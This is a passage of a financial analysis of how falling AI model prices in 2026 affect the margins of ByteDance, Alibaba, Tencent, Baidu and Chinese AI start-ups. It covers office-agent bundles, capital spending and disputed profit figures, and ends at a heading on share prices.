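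Liang Rubo also said that computing had gone through four great shifts in 50 years (personal computers, the web, mobile phones and now AI) and that AI was by far the largest. Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) reports his view that each shift had changed how companies used workplace software. His example was Microsoft, whose office software had done well through each shift and had held its position even more firmly than its operating system (董, *字节AI办公大重组*, 2026). He promised to put more resources into selling to companies.

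Others saw the reorganisation as a demotion for Lark. 野生编辑部 argues that office software is becoming an accessory to AI, and that Lark lost its independence despite doing well. Liang Rubo responded to such doubts in a speech, saying that ByteDance had spent more than two years perfecting Lark before releasing it. That doesn't settle whether Lark was demoted, since it could gain customers and still lose control over its own products.

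### Why a bundle might hold its price

A company that buys only tokens can switch suppliers easily, but switching is harder when an agent relies on the company's documents, chats, calendars and access rights. 王 gives the example of an employee who asks the agent to turn a project meeting record into a to-do list, combine it with data from a business spreadsheet and build a small web page from the result. Lark already holds the record and the spreadsheet, whereas someone would first have to connect an outside agent to them or copy them across.

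Suppose a company pays 100 yuan per employee per month for such a bundle, and the tokens in it would cost 20 yuan on the open market. If a rival halves its token price, the company could save at most 10 yuan per employee by switching models, and it would have to rebuild its connections. A company that spends 100 yuan on tokens alone would save 50 yuan and have little to rebuild. Credits also make prices harder to compare, because the customer no longer sees a price per million tokens.

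Lark's recent growth fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The nine in ten new customers who bought the AI products may have done so because the products worked well with Lark, or because ByteDance sold them cheaply as part of the deal.

Lark has also become easier for agents to use, with 767 functions available to them in September, up from 247 in March. The more of those functions a rival's agent can use, the easier it is for a customer to keep Lark and replace Doubao. Charging by use also weakens the protection, because an administrator who sees the credits run down each month has a reason to look for something cheaper. Tencent and Alibaba sell office agents too, so the bundles may also end up competing on price.

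The bundle also accounts for little of what ByteDance earns from AI so far. Doubao Work went on sale after July, so it contributed nothing to the $4 billion. Much of that money came from Seedance, whose price depends on how it compares with other video models, and from customers who buy tokens and can easily switch to another provider.

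## How would cheaper models cut ByteDance's margins?

Cheaper models would hurt ByteDance most where it sells tokens, because it would have to cut its own prices or lose customers. The damage to the whole company would be small. A 25% price cut on all $4 billion of annualised AI revenue would lower ByteDance's net margin by about 0.4 percentage points. That margin had already fallen by much more, from 21% in 2024 to 16.7% in the first half of 2026, a drop attributed in reports to the company's investment in AI.

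Semafor wrote in early August that a price war "threatens to erode margins" just as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were trying to earn more from selling AI to companies, citing the launches of Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Flash. "Margins" could mean the gross margin on AI products or a company's overall net margin, and the price war affects the two very differently.

### What halving a price does

A service that sells for 100 yuan and costs 40 yuan to provide makes a gross profit of 60 yuan, so its gross margin is 60%. If competition halves the price and the cost stays the same, gross profit falls to 10 yuan and gross margin to 20%. The seller then has to sell six times as much to earn the original 60 yuan. That takes about six times as much computing, which would raise the seller's computing costs from 40 yuan to 240 yuan.

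If the cost also halves, to 20 yuan, the seller makes 30 yuan on each 50-yuan sale and the gross margin is 60% again. But 30 yuan is half the old profit, so the seller still has to make twice as many sales to earn the same amount. A company can therefore report a steady gross margin while earning less money.

For any starting gross margin m, price cut d and fall in cost k, all written as fractions:

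- New gross margin = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − k) / (1 − d)
- Sales volume needed to keep the same gross profit, as a multiple of the old volume = m / [(1 − d) − (1 − m)(1 − k)]

The starting margin matters a great deal. The table shows what happens when the price halves and the cost doesn't change.

| Gross margin before | Gross margin after | Volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 2.25 times |
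| 70% | 40% | 3.5 times |
| 60% | 20% | 6 times |
| 40% | −20% | No volume is enough |

Sixfold growth is plausible in this market. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said in June that the market for model services was still growing fivefold to tenfold a year, according to Cheng's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*. But much of that growth would probably have come without a price cut. A seller that halves its price and grows sixfold earns the same gross profit as before, but without the cut it could have earned up to six times as much.

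ByteDance could also keep its prices and let some customers leave, but that doesn't protect its margin if it has already paid for the chips. Suppose the seller in the example loses half its customers but still has to pay 40 yuan for its servers. It takes in 50 yuan and makes 10, the same as if it had halved the price. ByteDance could offset some of the lost profit by using the idle chips for its own apps or for training models.

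### What ByteDance earns on its models

ByteDance publishes no gross margin for its AI business. Tan said Volcano Engine had always wanted "scale with gross margin", but he gave no figure.

He also said that Volcano Engine bases its prices on what a model is worth to the customer, not on a target margin, and that the customer's gain from switching should be at least two to three times the cost. His example was an advertisement that used to cost 100 yuan a second to film and costs a few yuan a second with Seedance. On this view, ByteDance cut its prices in 2024 because its models were not worth more, and it can charge more now because they are better. That works only while no rival offers a similar model for less, since customers compare Seedance with other video models as well as with film crews.

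Seedance is the only product with reported margins, and the reports differ. Cheng writes in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race* that the Chinese outlet LatePost put its gross margin at 70%, while several people in the industry estimated 90%. Tan responded that the figure was not that high. He had some reason to play it down, because customers who hear of a 90% margin tend to ask for discounts.

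ByteDance plausibly earns high margins on video. Seedance 2.0 costs nearly twice as much as other Chinese video models of its generation, and ByteDance gives no discounts on it, even to its own businesses. In April it offered the full version only to customers who committed at least 10 million yuan for a year. An entrepreneur told 36Kr that video models depend less on fast memory than language models do, so they can run on cheaper Chinese chips.

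If the 70% figure is right and ByteDance had to halve Seedance's price, gross margin would fall to 40%. With annual sales of 12 billion yuan before the cut, gross profit would fall by about $0.9 billion, from 8.4 billion yuan to 2.4 billion. A better video model from a rival could force such a cut. Customers switched quickly when Seedance 2.0 came out. On one video company's platform, where Kuaishou's Kling had been the most-used model, Seedance's share rose to nearly 70%.

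Language models are more exposed to price cuts. Cheng says their prices fell suddenly after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, leaving sellers with almost no pricing power. Volcano Engine had few strong models then and competed on value for money. Tan hopes that language models will eventually outsell Seedance, which made up more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from model services in June. If they do, more of ByteDance's revenue will come from the part of the market where prices fall fastest.

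He had some evidence that customers stay. Of the 100 companies that had each used more than a trillion tokens by December 2025, almost none had left by June. But he conceded that a company that uses a model only to speed up its programming can switch easily.

### Tokens, subscriptions and seats

Cheap models do not hurt everything ByteDance sells. Suppose a batch of tokens, a programmer's monthly subscription and a Lark seat each sell for 100 yuan and cost 40 yuan to provide. Computing makes up the whole cost of the tokens and the subscription, but only half the cost of the seat, which also includes expenses such as storage and customer support. Now suppose the computing cost of a token halves and competition halves its price.

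| Product | Revenue | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Tokens | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Subscription, same use | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Subscription, four times the use | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Lark seat | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70% |

The token business loses half its gross profit even though its costs fall as fast as its prices. A subscription becomes more profitable at first because subscribers keep paying the same fee. That gain disappears if they use the service much more, and rivals may offer bigger allowances at the same price.

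Cheaper tokens lower costs for Lark, ByteDance's workplace software, so Lark gains as long as it can keep its seat price. Commentators who worried that cheaper models would hurt ByteDance's enterprise plans were mostly wrong about Lark. The threat to Lark comes from other workplace software. If Alibaba or Tencent adds an equally good agent to its own office tools at no extra charge, Lark may have to do the same and bear the computing cost without any new revenue.

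ByteDance both produces and uses tokens, so a lower market price doesn't automatically reduce its costs. When Lark uses a Doubao model, the cost to ByteDance is the chip time, whatever Volcano Engine charges Lark. ByteDance saves money only if it makes its own models cheaper to run or replaces them with a cheaper outside model. The price war makes both easier, since ByteDance can run V4-Flash without paying a license fee and study its published design.

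### The cost of free Doubao

ByteDance's free Doubao app uses a great many of the company's tokens. In the first half of 2026, the app's computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day, far more than the app earned, according to LatePost reporting cited by 野生编辑部. At 50 million yuan a day, that would be about 18 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) a year.

The brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated in May that ByteDance's AI services as a whole, including free Doubao, cost between 132 million and 240 million yuan a day. That is 48 to 88 billion yuan a year, or about $7 billion to $13 billion. 野生编辑部 uses the upper figure to suggest an annual loss of nearly 100 billion yuan, which is too high because even the upper estimate is only 88 billion yuan before subtracting revenue. With annualised revenue of 27.2 billion yuan, the loss would be about 21 to 60 billion yuan, or $3 billion to $9 billion.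 This range is rough because it combines a cost estimate from May with ByteDance's revenue in July.

野生编辑部 also values the 180 trillion tokens that Doubao models process each day at 33 to 66 billion yuan a year. This estimate uses the low end of public prices, so it reflects what ByteDance could charge for the tokens rather than what they cost to produce.

If the broker is roughly right, ByteDance could gain more from cheaper computing than it would lose from cheaper tokens. A 25% price cut on $4 billion of sales would cost it $1 billion, or 6.8 billion yuan. A fall of 8% to 14% in its running costs would make up for that. More efficient models could therefore help the free app more than any other part of ByteDance, although the company could easily use up the savings by giving users longer answers or more capable agents.

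Charging for the professional version has probably done little to cut the cost of serving free users. Doubao lost about 6.1 million users, or 1.81% of the total, after the paid plans arrived, according to a media estimate that 野生编辑部 treats with caution. Most were light users, who cost little to serve.

### Profit in the first half of 2026

ByteDance's net profit was $20 billion in the first half of 2026, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier. Three people with knowledge of the results gave the figure to The Information. Revenue rose by about 30% to $120 billion, with a strong contribution from TikTok's advertising and e-commerce outside China, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

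凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) puts ByteDance's net margin at 26% for 2023, 21% for 2024 and about 16.7% for the first half of 2026, and adds that the company did not comment. 凤凰网's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) puts 2025 net profit at $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion. That is a margin of about 21%, so on these figures the full-year margin held steady in 2025.

The growth rates imply that ByteDance's profit margin had begun to fall by late 2025, months before DeepSeek made its V4-Pro discount permanent. They put revenue in the first half of 2025 at about $92 billion and profit at $20 billion to $22 billion, a margin of 22% to 24%. Subtracting these from the 2025 totals leaves a margin of about 19% to 20% for the second half. This calculation works only if all the figures follow the same accounting rules, which the reports don't confirm.

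There was no sign of third-quarter figures from ByteDance by early December. It is a private company and does not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot yet see how the August price changes affected its profit.

### Did profit fall or rise in 2025?

Three very different accounts of ByteDance's 2025 profit are in circulation:

- It fell by more than 70%. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, applied this to a 2024 profit of $33 billion and arrived at about $9 billion.
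- It rose by 27% to $42 billion, the figure in The Information's report of September 2026.
- It was about $50 billion. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) projected this in December 2025, after the company had earned about $40 billion in three quarters.

The Standard cites Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, as saying that the first figure follows International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and includes changes in preferred stock and the cost of share options. Without those items, he said, both revenue and profit grew.

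Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares that they can convert into ordinary ones. Under IFRS, a company may have to treat these shares as debt and revalue them each year. If the shares are worth $50 billion and the company's valuation rises by 40%, the debt grows by $20 billion and the company records a $20 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything.

Some reports nevertheless blamed AI for the whole fall. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) was headlined "ByteDance’s profit plunges 70% on aggressive AI spending", although its text quotes Li's explanation. Li had an interest in reassuring people, but the figures support his explanation. Profit fell by $24 billion, from $33 billion to $9 billion. ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan, or $22 billion, on AI infrastructure in 2025, and if that equipment lasts five years, only about $4.4 billion of the cost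 counts against profit in a full year. Research and rented computing would add to that, but probably not enough to explain the rest of the fall.

The $42 billion figure fits Li's account of profit without the share items. A 27% rise to $42 billion implies a 2024 profit of $33 billion, the same number Lv used. Lv may therefore have reached $9 billion by applying an IFRS percentage to a starting figure from a different measure, which would make the result unreliable.

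The gap between $42 billion and $50 billion is harder to explain. The two news organisations' sources more likely left out different costs than disagreed because of heavy spending late in the year. Such spending could have brought the final result below Bloomberg's December projection, but Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) still gave roughly $50 billion in May, well after the year had ended. Also, if ByteDance earned $40 billion in three quarters and $42 billion in the year, it made only $2 billion in the last quarter.

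野生编辑部 mixes different measures of profit in one article. It reports that profit fell by over 70% in 2025, but also that planned AI spending of 200 billion yuan equals 60% of the year's profit, which implies a profit of about $49 billion.

### Could price cuts explain the lower margin?

The August launches can't have affected the first half of 2026, which ended on 30 June. DeepSeek's permanent discount and the June round of cuts fell within that period, but ByteDance hardly took part and raised some of its own prices.

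ByteDance's AI business is also too small to have moved the company's margin that much. At the first-half rate, the company would earn $40 billion on $240 billion of revenue in a year. The table shows the effect of cutting AI prices without gaining customers, ignoring tax.

| AI prices | Group revenue | Group profit | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $240 billion | $40 billion | 16.7% |
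| 25% lower | $239 billion | $39 billion | 16.3% |
| 50% lower | $238 billion | $38 billion | 16.0% |
| Free | $236 billion | $36 billion | 15.3% |

Even if ByteDance gave away every model, its net margin would fall by only 1.4 points, compared with the 4.3-point fall from 21% to 16.7%, which was worth about $10 billion a year. The figures in the table are for a cut to all of ByteDance's AI prices, including Seedance's. If only its language models became 25% cheaper, ByteDance would lose about half a billion dollars, or 0.2 points of margin.

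The same cut would be serious for the AI business. If that business has a gross margin of 60%, a 25% price cut would lower the margin to 47% and reduce gross profit by more than 40%. The effect would be visible in Volcano Engine's results long before it was visible in the group's.

This could change as the business grows. If AI sales reached $20 billion a year and everything else stayed the same, a 25% price cut would cost $5 billion and lower the group's net margin by 1.8 percentage points.

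AI investment, the cause given by The Information's sources, is a better explanation for the fall in margin, but probably not the only one. Li said ByteDance's operating margin dipped in the second half of 2025 partly because Douyin's e-commerce business was growing more slowly. A report cited by The Standard in April also forecast that a new data security joint venture in the US would put pressure on the net margin in 2026. None of the reports gives the number of percentage points due to each cause.

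### Capital spending and borrowing

ByteDance raised its investment plans several times. In December 2025 it planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, more than half of it on advanced chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). By early May it had raised the plan by at least 25%, to 200 billion yuan or more (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Part of the increase covered higher memory prices rather than extra computing power.

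Later that month Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering spending as much as $70 billion for the year, about three times the December plan. The company also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if economic conditions stayed good, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). These figures were under discussion, and ByteDance may have spent less.

Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance would pay for much of the $70 billion out of its 2025 profit. It also sought a $20 billion loan in July. Banks offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance took $29.6 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. The three-year loan can be extended to five years and is the company's largest overseas borrowing. Its previous loan of this kind, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion from more than 20 lenders.

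The loan is for general corporate purposes, so ByteDance doesn't have to spend it on data centres. Borrowing lowers profit only through interest. At an assumed rate of 5%, interest would be about $1.5 billion a year, more than ByteDance would lose from a 25% cut in AI prices.

Capital spending reduces margins more slowly, but by much more. If ByteDance did spend $70 billion and everything it bought lasted five years, the charge against profit would be $14 billion a year, or 5.8 percentage points of net margin on $240 billion of revenue. The true charge would be lower because buildings last much longer than chips. Only a small part of it can have appeared in the first-half accounts, since ByteDance was still buying the equipment. The investment could therefore reduce its margin further in 2027 even if token prices stop falling.

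Whether that happens depends on how fast revenue grows and what the chips cost. ByteDance was already giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget in May. In December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Cheaper chips would suit Seedance in particular. The saving is less certain for language models, because a chip with slower memory produces fewer tokens an hour and can cost more per token even if it is cheaper to buy.

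## What happened to the margins of ByteDance's competitors?

The price war did not visibly hurt the big companies' cloud margins. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of 14.5% in July to September 2026, up from about 12% in the previous quarter, and Tencent said its cloud gross margin had also improved. Both companies lost much more on developing models and giving them away than their cloud businesses gained. Start-ups such as Zhipu and DeepSeek sold no other cloud services, so token prices mattered far more to them.

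Alibaba's April to June results, published on 20 August, cover the June price cuts but not the August launches. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba published their July to September results between 16 and 19 November. Those results cover the launches, but they are an imperfect test of the effect of very low prices because DeepSeek raised the new V4-Flash's price after only 17 days.

### Cloud profits

Alibaba measures each division's profit as adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax, share-based pay and the amortisation of intangible assets. It deducts the depreciation of servers, so it is stricter than gross margin. The first column below comes from Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and the second from 第一财经, except for AI product revenue, which comes from 程 (2026), *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

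| Alibaba, billion yuan | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| AI product revenue | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud profit (adjusted EBITA) | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Cloud margin | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Group capital expenditure | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Group free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Alibaba's AI product revenue doubled in six months from the 9.0 billion yuan that Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) reports for January to March. If falling token prices reduced Alibaba's revenue, growth in use more than made up for it.

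The rise in margin doesn't prove that tokens became more profitable. AI products brought in only 29% of cloud revenue in July to September, and the accounts don't separate token sales from the rental of computing power. Alibaba had also raised its prices for AI computing in the spring, which could have lifted the margin even if it sold some of its models more cheaply.

Tencent's cloud revenue grew by 35% in July to September, though the company gave no amount. Revenue from model-as-a-service more than tripled in a single quarter, and revenue from renting out AI chips rose by more than 30% on a year earlier, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, credited the higher cloud gross margin to these two businesses and to WorkBuddy, the company's office agent (李, *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, 2026).

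Outsiders can't check Ma's statement, because Tencent reports cloud together with payments, loans and wealth management. The combined division's gross margin fell from 52% to 50% during the quarter, but Ma's statement could still be true. If cloud earns a lower margin than financial services and grows faster, it pulls the average down even while its own margin improves.

### Losses on models and free apps

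Alibaba reports much of the cost of its models outside its cloud results, in a separate division called AI Labs and Applications. The division includes its model laboratories, the free Qwen app and the office agent QwenWork. It had revenue of 3.3 billion yuan in April to June and lost 13.9 billion, compared with a loss of 3.2 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI and the cost of running models for the Qwen app.

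Alibaba's Cloud and AI Labs divisions together lost 0.8 billion yuan in April to June 2025 and 8.2 billion in the same months of 2026. Alibaba's 14.5% cloud margin excludes AI Labs' costs. A start-up that develops its own models has to report both kinds of cost in one set of accounts, so its margins are not comparable with that figure.

Revenue at Alibaba's AI Labs rose to 4.4 billion yuan in July to September, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reports that AI Labs' loss grew, which is probably a comparison with the previous year. Subtracting the profits of the cloud and e-commerce divisions from Alibaba's total leaves a loss of about 15.1 billion yuan for AI Labs and the remaining businesses, compared with 18.0 billion in April to June and about 6.3 billion in July to September 2025. These losses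 therefore more than doubled in a year, but they may have peaked.

The effect of AI prices is hard to see in Alibaba's overall profit. The group's adjusted EBITA rose by 260% in July to September, mostly because it lost less money in the costly competition over rapid delivery of meals and groceries. Investment gains also raised its net profit substantially.

Tencent shows what AI costs it more directly, by publishing operating profit with and without its "new AI products". These are mainly the Hy models, the Yuanbao chatbot, WorkBuddy, the programming tool CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. The table uses Tencent's announcement of its third-quarter results (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates in the announcement.

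| Tencent, billion yuan | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 72.6 | 75.6 | 68.1 |
| Operating profit without new AI products | about 77 | about 86 | 83.3 |
| Cost of new AI products to profit | about 4.5 | about 10 | 15.2 |
| Capital expenditure | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 |

Tencent's operating profit, excluding share-based pay and some one-off items, fell by 6% over the year. It would have risen by 8% without the new products, which cost the company 15.2 billion yuan in one quarter, or 7.3% of its revenue.

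Lower token prices can explain very little of that cost. Tencent's research spending rose by 42%, or roughly 9.5 billion yuan, to 32.4 billion. Running AI also raised costs in older businesses such as advertising, where Tencent's gross margin fell from 57% to 52% in a year. Tencent attributed the drop to AI operating costs and the cost of making short dramas.

### What managers said about prices and costs

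Tencent's managers attributed lower prices to greater efficiency. On 16 November, the company released Hy4 flash, a small version of its main model, Hy4, at a 95% lower price. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, argued that Tencent could now produce many more tokens from the same chips. Its president, Martin Lau, said computing efficiency was doubling every year, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

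Even if its cost per token also falls by 95%, Tencent has to sell 20 times as many tokens on Hy4 flash to earn the gross profit it would have made on Hy4. Demand was strong on the new model's first day, when customers used more than 50 trillion tokens. But first-day use often includes a lot of testing, and Tencent did not say how many of those tokens customers paid for.

Lau expected equipment to stay expensive through 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028. Tencent plans to keep its cash spending on equipment near its current peak until then. He also said new restrictions on advanced chips had reduced the computing power Chinese companies could buy or rent, including abroad, and might delay Tencent's next model. Mitchell did not expect the restrictions to slow cloud growth, because Chinese chips can run WorkBuddy and the models Tencent sells through its cloud. A chip shortage also discourages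 a price war, because sellers with full servers have no reason to cut prices.

The chips these companies have bought will reduce their profits for years. Alibaba's capital expenditure in April to June exceeded the revenue of its cloud business. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* notes that this expenditure had more than doubled from the previous quarter. Alibaba's reasons for the increase included higher component prices and uneven timing of purchases.

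Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan in the six months to September. If everything it bought lasted five years, depreciation would be about 5.9 billion yuan a quarter, or two-thirds of the cloud business's latest quarterly profit. The actual figure will be lower, partly because some of the spending was for other parts of the company. But the cloud business still has to keep growing quickly to hold its margin. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, promised to invest prudently and to make free cash flow positive again as early as possible.

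Tencent is at a similar stage. Depreciation of its property and equipment reached 12.0 billion yuan in July to September, 64% more than a year earlier, while capital expenditure was more than six times as high. It also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power. Its free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan and would have been +16.9 billion without those advance payments. Tencent went from having 58 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June to having 14 billion more debt than cash at the end of September.

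### Baidu's growth came from renting out chips

Baidu earned 8.2 billion yuan from AI cloud infrastructure between July and September, 94% more than a year earlier, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Growth had been 50% in the previous quarter. Revenue from outside customers who bought tokens on Qianfan, Baidu's model platform, was almost 13 times as high as a year before. Baidu did not give the amount, so that revenue may have been very small to begin with.

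The 94% overstates how fast the business was expanding in 2026. Baidu's cloud infrastructure revenue was 8.8 billion yuan in January to March, according to Xinhua, and growth rates for the latest quarter imply that it fell to about 7.4 billion in April to June. Large contracts can make a cloud company's revenue vary widely from quarter to quarter.

All of the growth in Baidu's AI revenue over the year came from selling computing power. Revenue from AI applications stayed flat at 2.6 billion yuan, and revenue from its newer AI-based advertising fell by 15% (快马财媒, *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工*, 2026). Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has repeatedly argued that applications will be more profitable in the long run than computing power or tokens, but Baidu's sales have so far shifted toward computing power.

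The larger threat to Baidu's margin was the decline of its search advertising. Online marketing revenue fell by 22% to 11.9 billion yuan, partly because advertisers spent less and partly because AI answers at the top of the page gave users less reason to click on ads. 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) puts adjusted operating profit for Baidu's main business, which excludes its video service iQiyi, at 1.69 billion yuan, or 6.8% of revenue. Search advertising is very profitable, so replacing 100 yuan of advertising revenue with 100 yuan of chip rental revenue lowers profit even if neither price changes.

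Baidu's customers seem to be committing for longer. Its three largest chip-rental customers all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, one of them six times as long as its predecessor. Li said investments in AI cloud infrastructure were paying for themselves sooner. These details come from a sponsored article on Caixin's website, *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), so they present Baidu favorably.

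According to the same article, Li told a conference in November that managers kept asking him why their token bills were rising while their revenue and profit were not. Some companies that had used tokens freely were tightening their budgets, which is bad for anyone selling tokens. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 80% said AI had made them more efficient, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. About a fifth said that running costs, tokens above all, limited how much their companies used AI. Lower prices would help those customers, but they might use more tokens and spend the same amount.

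### Companies that depend on selling models

A cloud company can earn money by hosting another developer's cheap model and selling the customer other services, but a start-up has to pay for research out of what it earns on its own models, and often has to rent its chips.

Suppose a start-up sells tokens for 100 yuan that cost 40 yuan to serve, and spends 50 yuan on research, leaving a profit of 10 yuan. If the price and the serving cost both fall by 30%, its gross margin stays at 60%, but its gross profit drops from 60 yuan to 42 yuan and no longer covers the research. A cloud company that hosts another developer's open-weight model at the same price and serving cost would still make 42 yuan, less its other overheads, because it doesn't pay for research on that model.

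Zhipu's annualised revenue reached 6.8 billion yuan in July, more than nine times its revenue for all of 2025. Reporters from the Chinese outlet 南都N视频 confirmed the July figure with several sources, according to 野生编辑部. The annualised figure also exceeded Zhipu's total spending in 2025, which was roughly 5.4 billion yuan, calculated from its revenue and loss. Zhipu may still have been losing money in July, because serving so many more customers takes far more chips.

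Zhipu kept its prices high through the summer, and DeepSeek's price increase in August made them easier to defend. On 18 August 第一财经 reported that the blended API price of GLM-5.2, which averages the prices of different kinds of token, was still "2.2 times higher" than the new off-peak price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Read literally, that means 3.2 times the DeepSeek price.

The list prices for output suggest a smaller gap. V4-Pro's new off-peak price of 13.5 yuan was about $1.98 per million tokens, and Zhipu charged $4.40, which is 2.2 times as much. The blended gap may well be wider, because DeepSeek charges so little for cached input, but the report may also have confused "2.2 times higher" with "2.2 times as high". The comparison for output changed a great deal in August:

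| V4-Pro output price | Dollars per million tokens | GLM-5.2's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 August | $0.87 | 5.1 |
| Off-peak from 17 August | $1.98 | 2.2 |
| Peak from 17 August | $3.96 | 1.1 |

During Chinese working hours, GLM-5.2's output cost only 11% more than V4-Pro's. By then V4-Pro also scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. Zhipu responded on 14 August with GLM-5.3, an improved model of the same size, initially at the same price.

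MiniMax, which halved the price of its M3 model in June, was less able than Zhipu to hold its prices because V4-Pro performed as well as M3 and cost much less. 第一财经 reported in August that investors doubted whether MiniMax's revenue could keep growing, and criticised the company for switching its attention between consumer apps, video and programming. OpenAI's price cut for Luna gave MiniMax's overseas customers another cheap alternative.

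DeepSeek's annualised revenue was between $400 million and $500 million in July, The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter. That was about half of the $1 billion that Liang Wenfeng thought would cover all its costs.

The August increase could have closed most of the gap. Averaged over a week of round-the-clock use, the example programming job on V4-Flash cost about 2.2 times as much as before. If customers had used the API as much as in July, DeepSeek's annualised revenue would have risen to $0.8–1.0 billion, or $0.6–0.8 billion at September's lower prices. DeepSeek has not published its actual sales, and some customers may have left or moved their work to quieter hours.

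Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $300 million in June, before it launched the much more expensive Kimi K3. Moonshot had too little computing power to serve everyone and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, according to 野生编辑部. It needed more chips, and lower prices would only have attracted more customers it couldn't serve. Unlike Alibaba and Tencent, which can pay for chips in advance from their shopping and games profits, Moonshot has to raise the money from investors.

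### Office agents

Tencent and Alibaba, like ByteDance, have moved into office agents, and Tencent's WorkBuddy had an early lead. In June it received 21 million of the roughly 60 million visits to China's 17 main desktop office agents. By early November it had more than 10 million daily users, who together used over 100 trillion tokens a day. Its revenue from July to September was more than five times the previous quarter's. In mid-November Lau said WorkBuddy's annualised revenue, based on the previous seven days, was above $500 million, more than twice that of Tencent's video-meeting service.

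Tencent's WorkBuddy brings in about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, less than a quarter of the 0.41 yuan that ByteDance earned across all its Doubao tokens in the summer. A typical WorkBuddy user consumes about 10 million tokens a day and brings in about 0.91 yuan. If 95% of those tokens were cached input, 4% fresh input and 1% output, they would cost 0.99 yuan at DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash. Tencent's own costs may be well below DeepSeek's prices, but revenue this low leaves little for staff, development and marketing.

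Tencent has not reported a profit for WorkBuddy. It includes the agent among the new AI products that cost it 15.2 billion yuan in the quarter, but doesn't say how much of that was due to WorkBuddy. Ma's remark that WorkBuddy helped to raise the cloud's gross margin is hard to reconcile with such low revenue per token, unless Tencent records the cost of free use outside its cloud business. Alternatively, WorkBuddy may be profitable on paying customers but not on free users.

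Advertising is a small part of the cost of Tencent's new AI products. 董 cites media estimates that Tencent spent close to 100 million yuan on outdoor advertising for WorkBuddy in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Tencent's sales and marketing expenses rose by about 680 million yuan from a year earlier, mainly because it promoted WorkBuddy and other AI products. Even if the whole increase had gone to WorkBuddy, it would be under 5% of the cost of the new AI products.

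Alibaba started later, around the beginning of August, when it combined three agents, QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong, into a single product called QwenWork and opened it for public testing. The head of DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat and meeting app, took charge of QwenWork. Alibaba is connecting it to DingTalk to reach companies that already use the app, much as ByteDance is doing with Doubao Work and Lark. A second version, out by November, is meant for teams as well as individuals.

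Alibaba reports QwenWork's results as part of its AI Labs and Applications division, so it hasn't shown a profit on QwenWork either. The division's revenue grew by a third, or 1.1 billion yuan, between the June and September quarters, and QwenWork may have contributed to that. But the September quarter's revenue of 4.4 billion yuan was still less than a third of the division's loss in the June quarter.

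## How did Chinese technology shares react?

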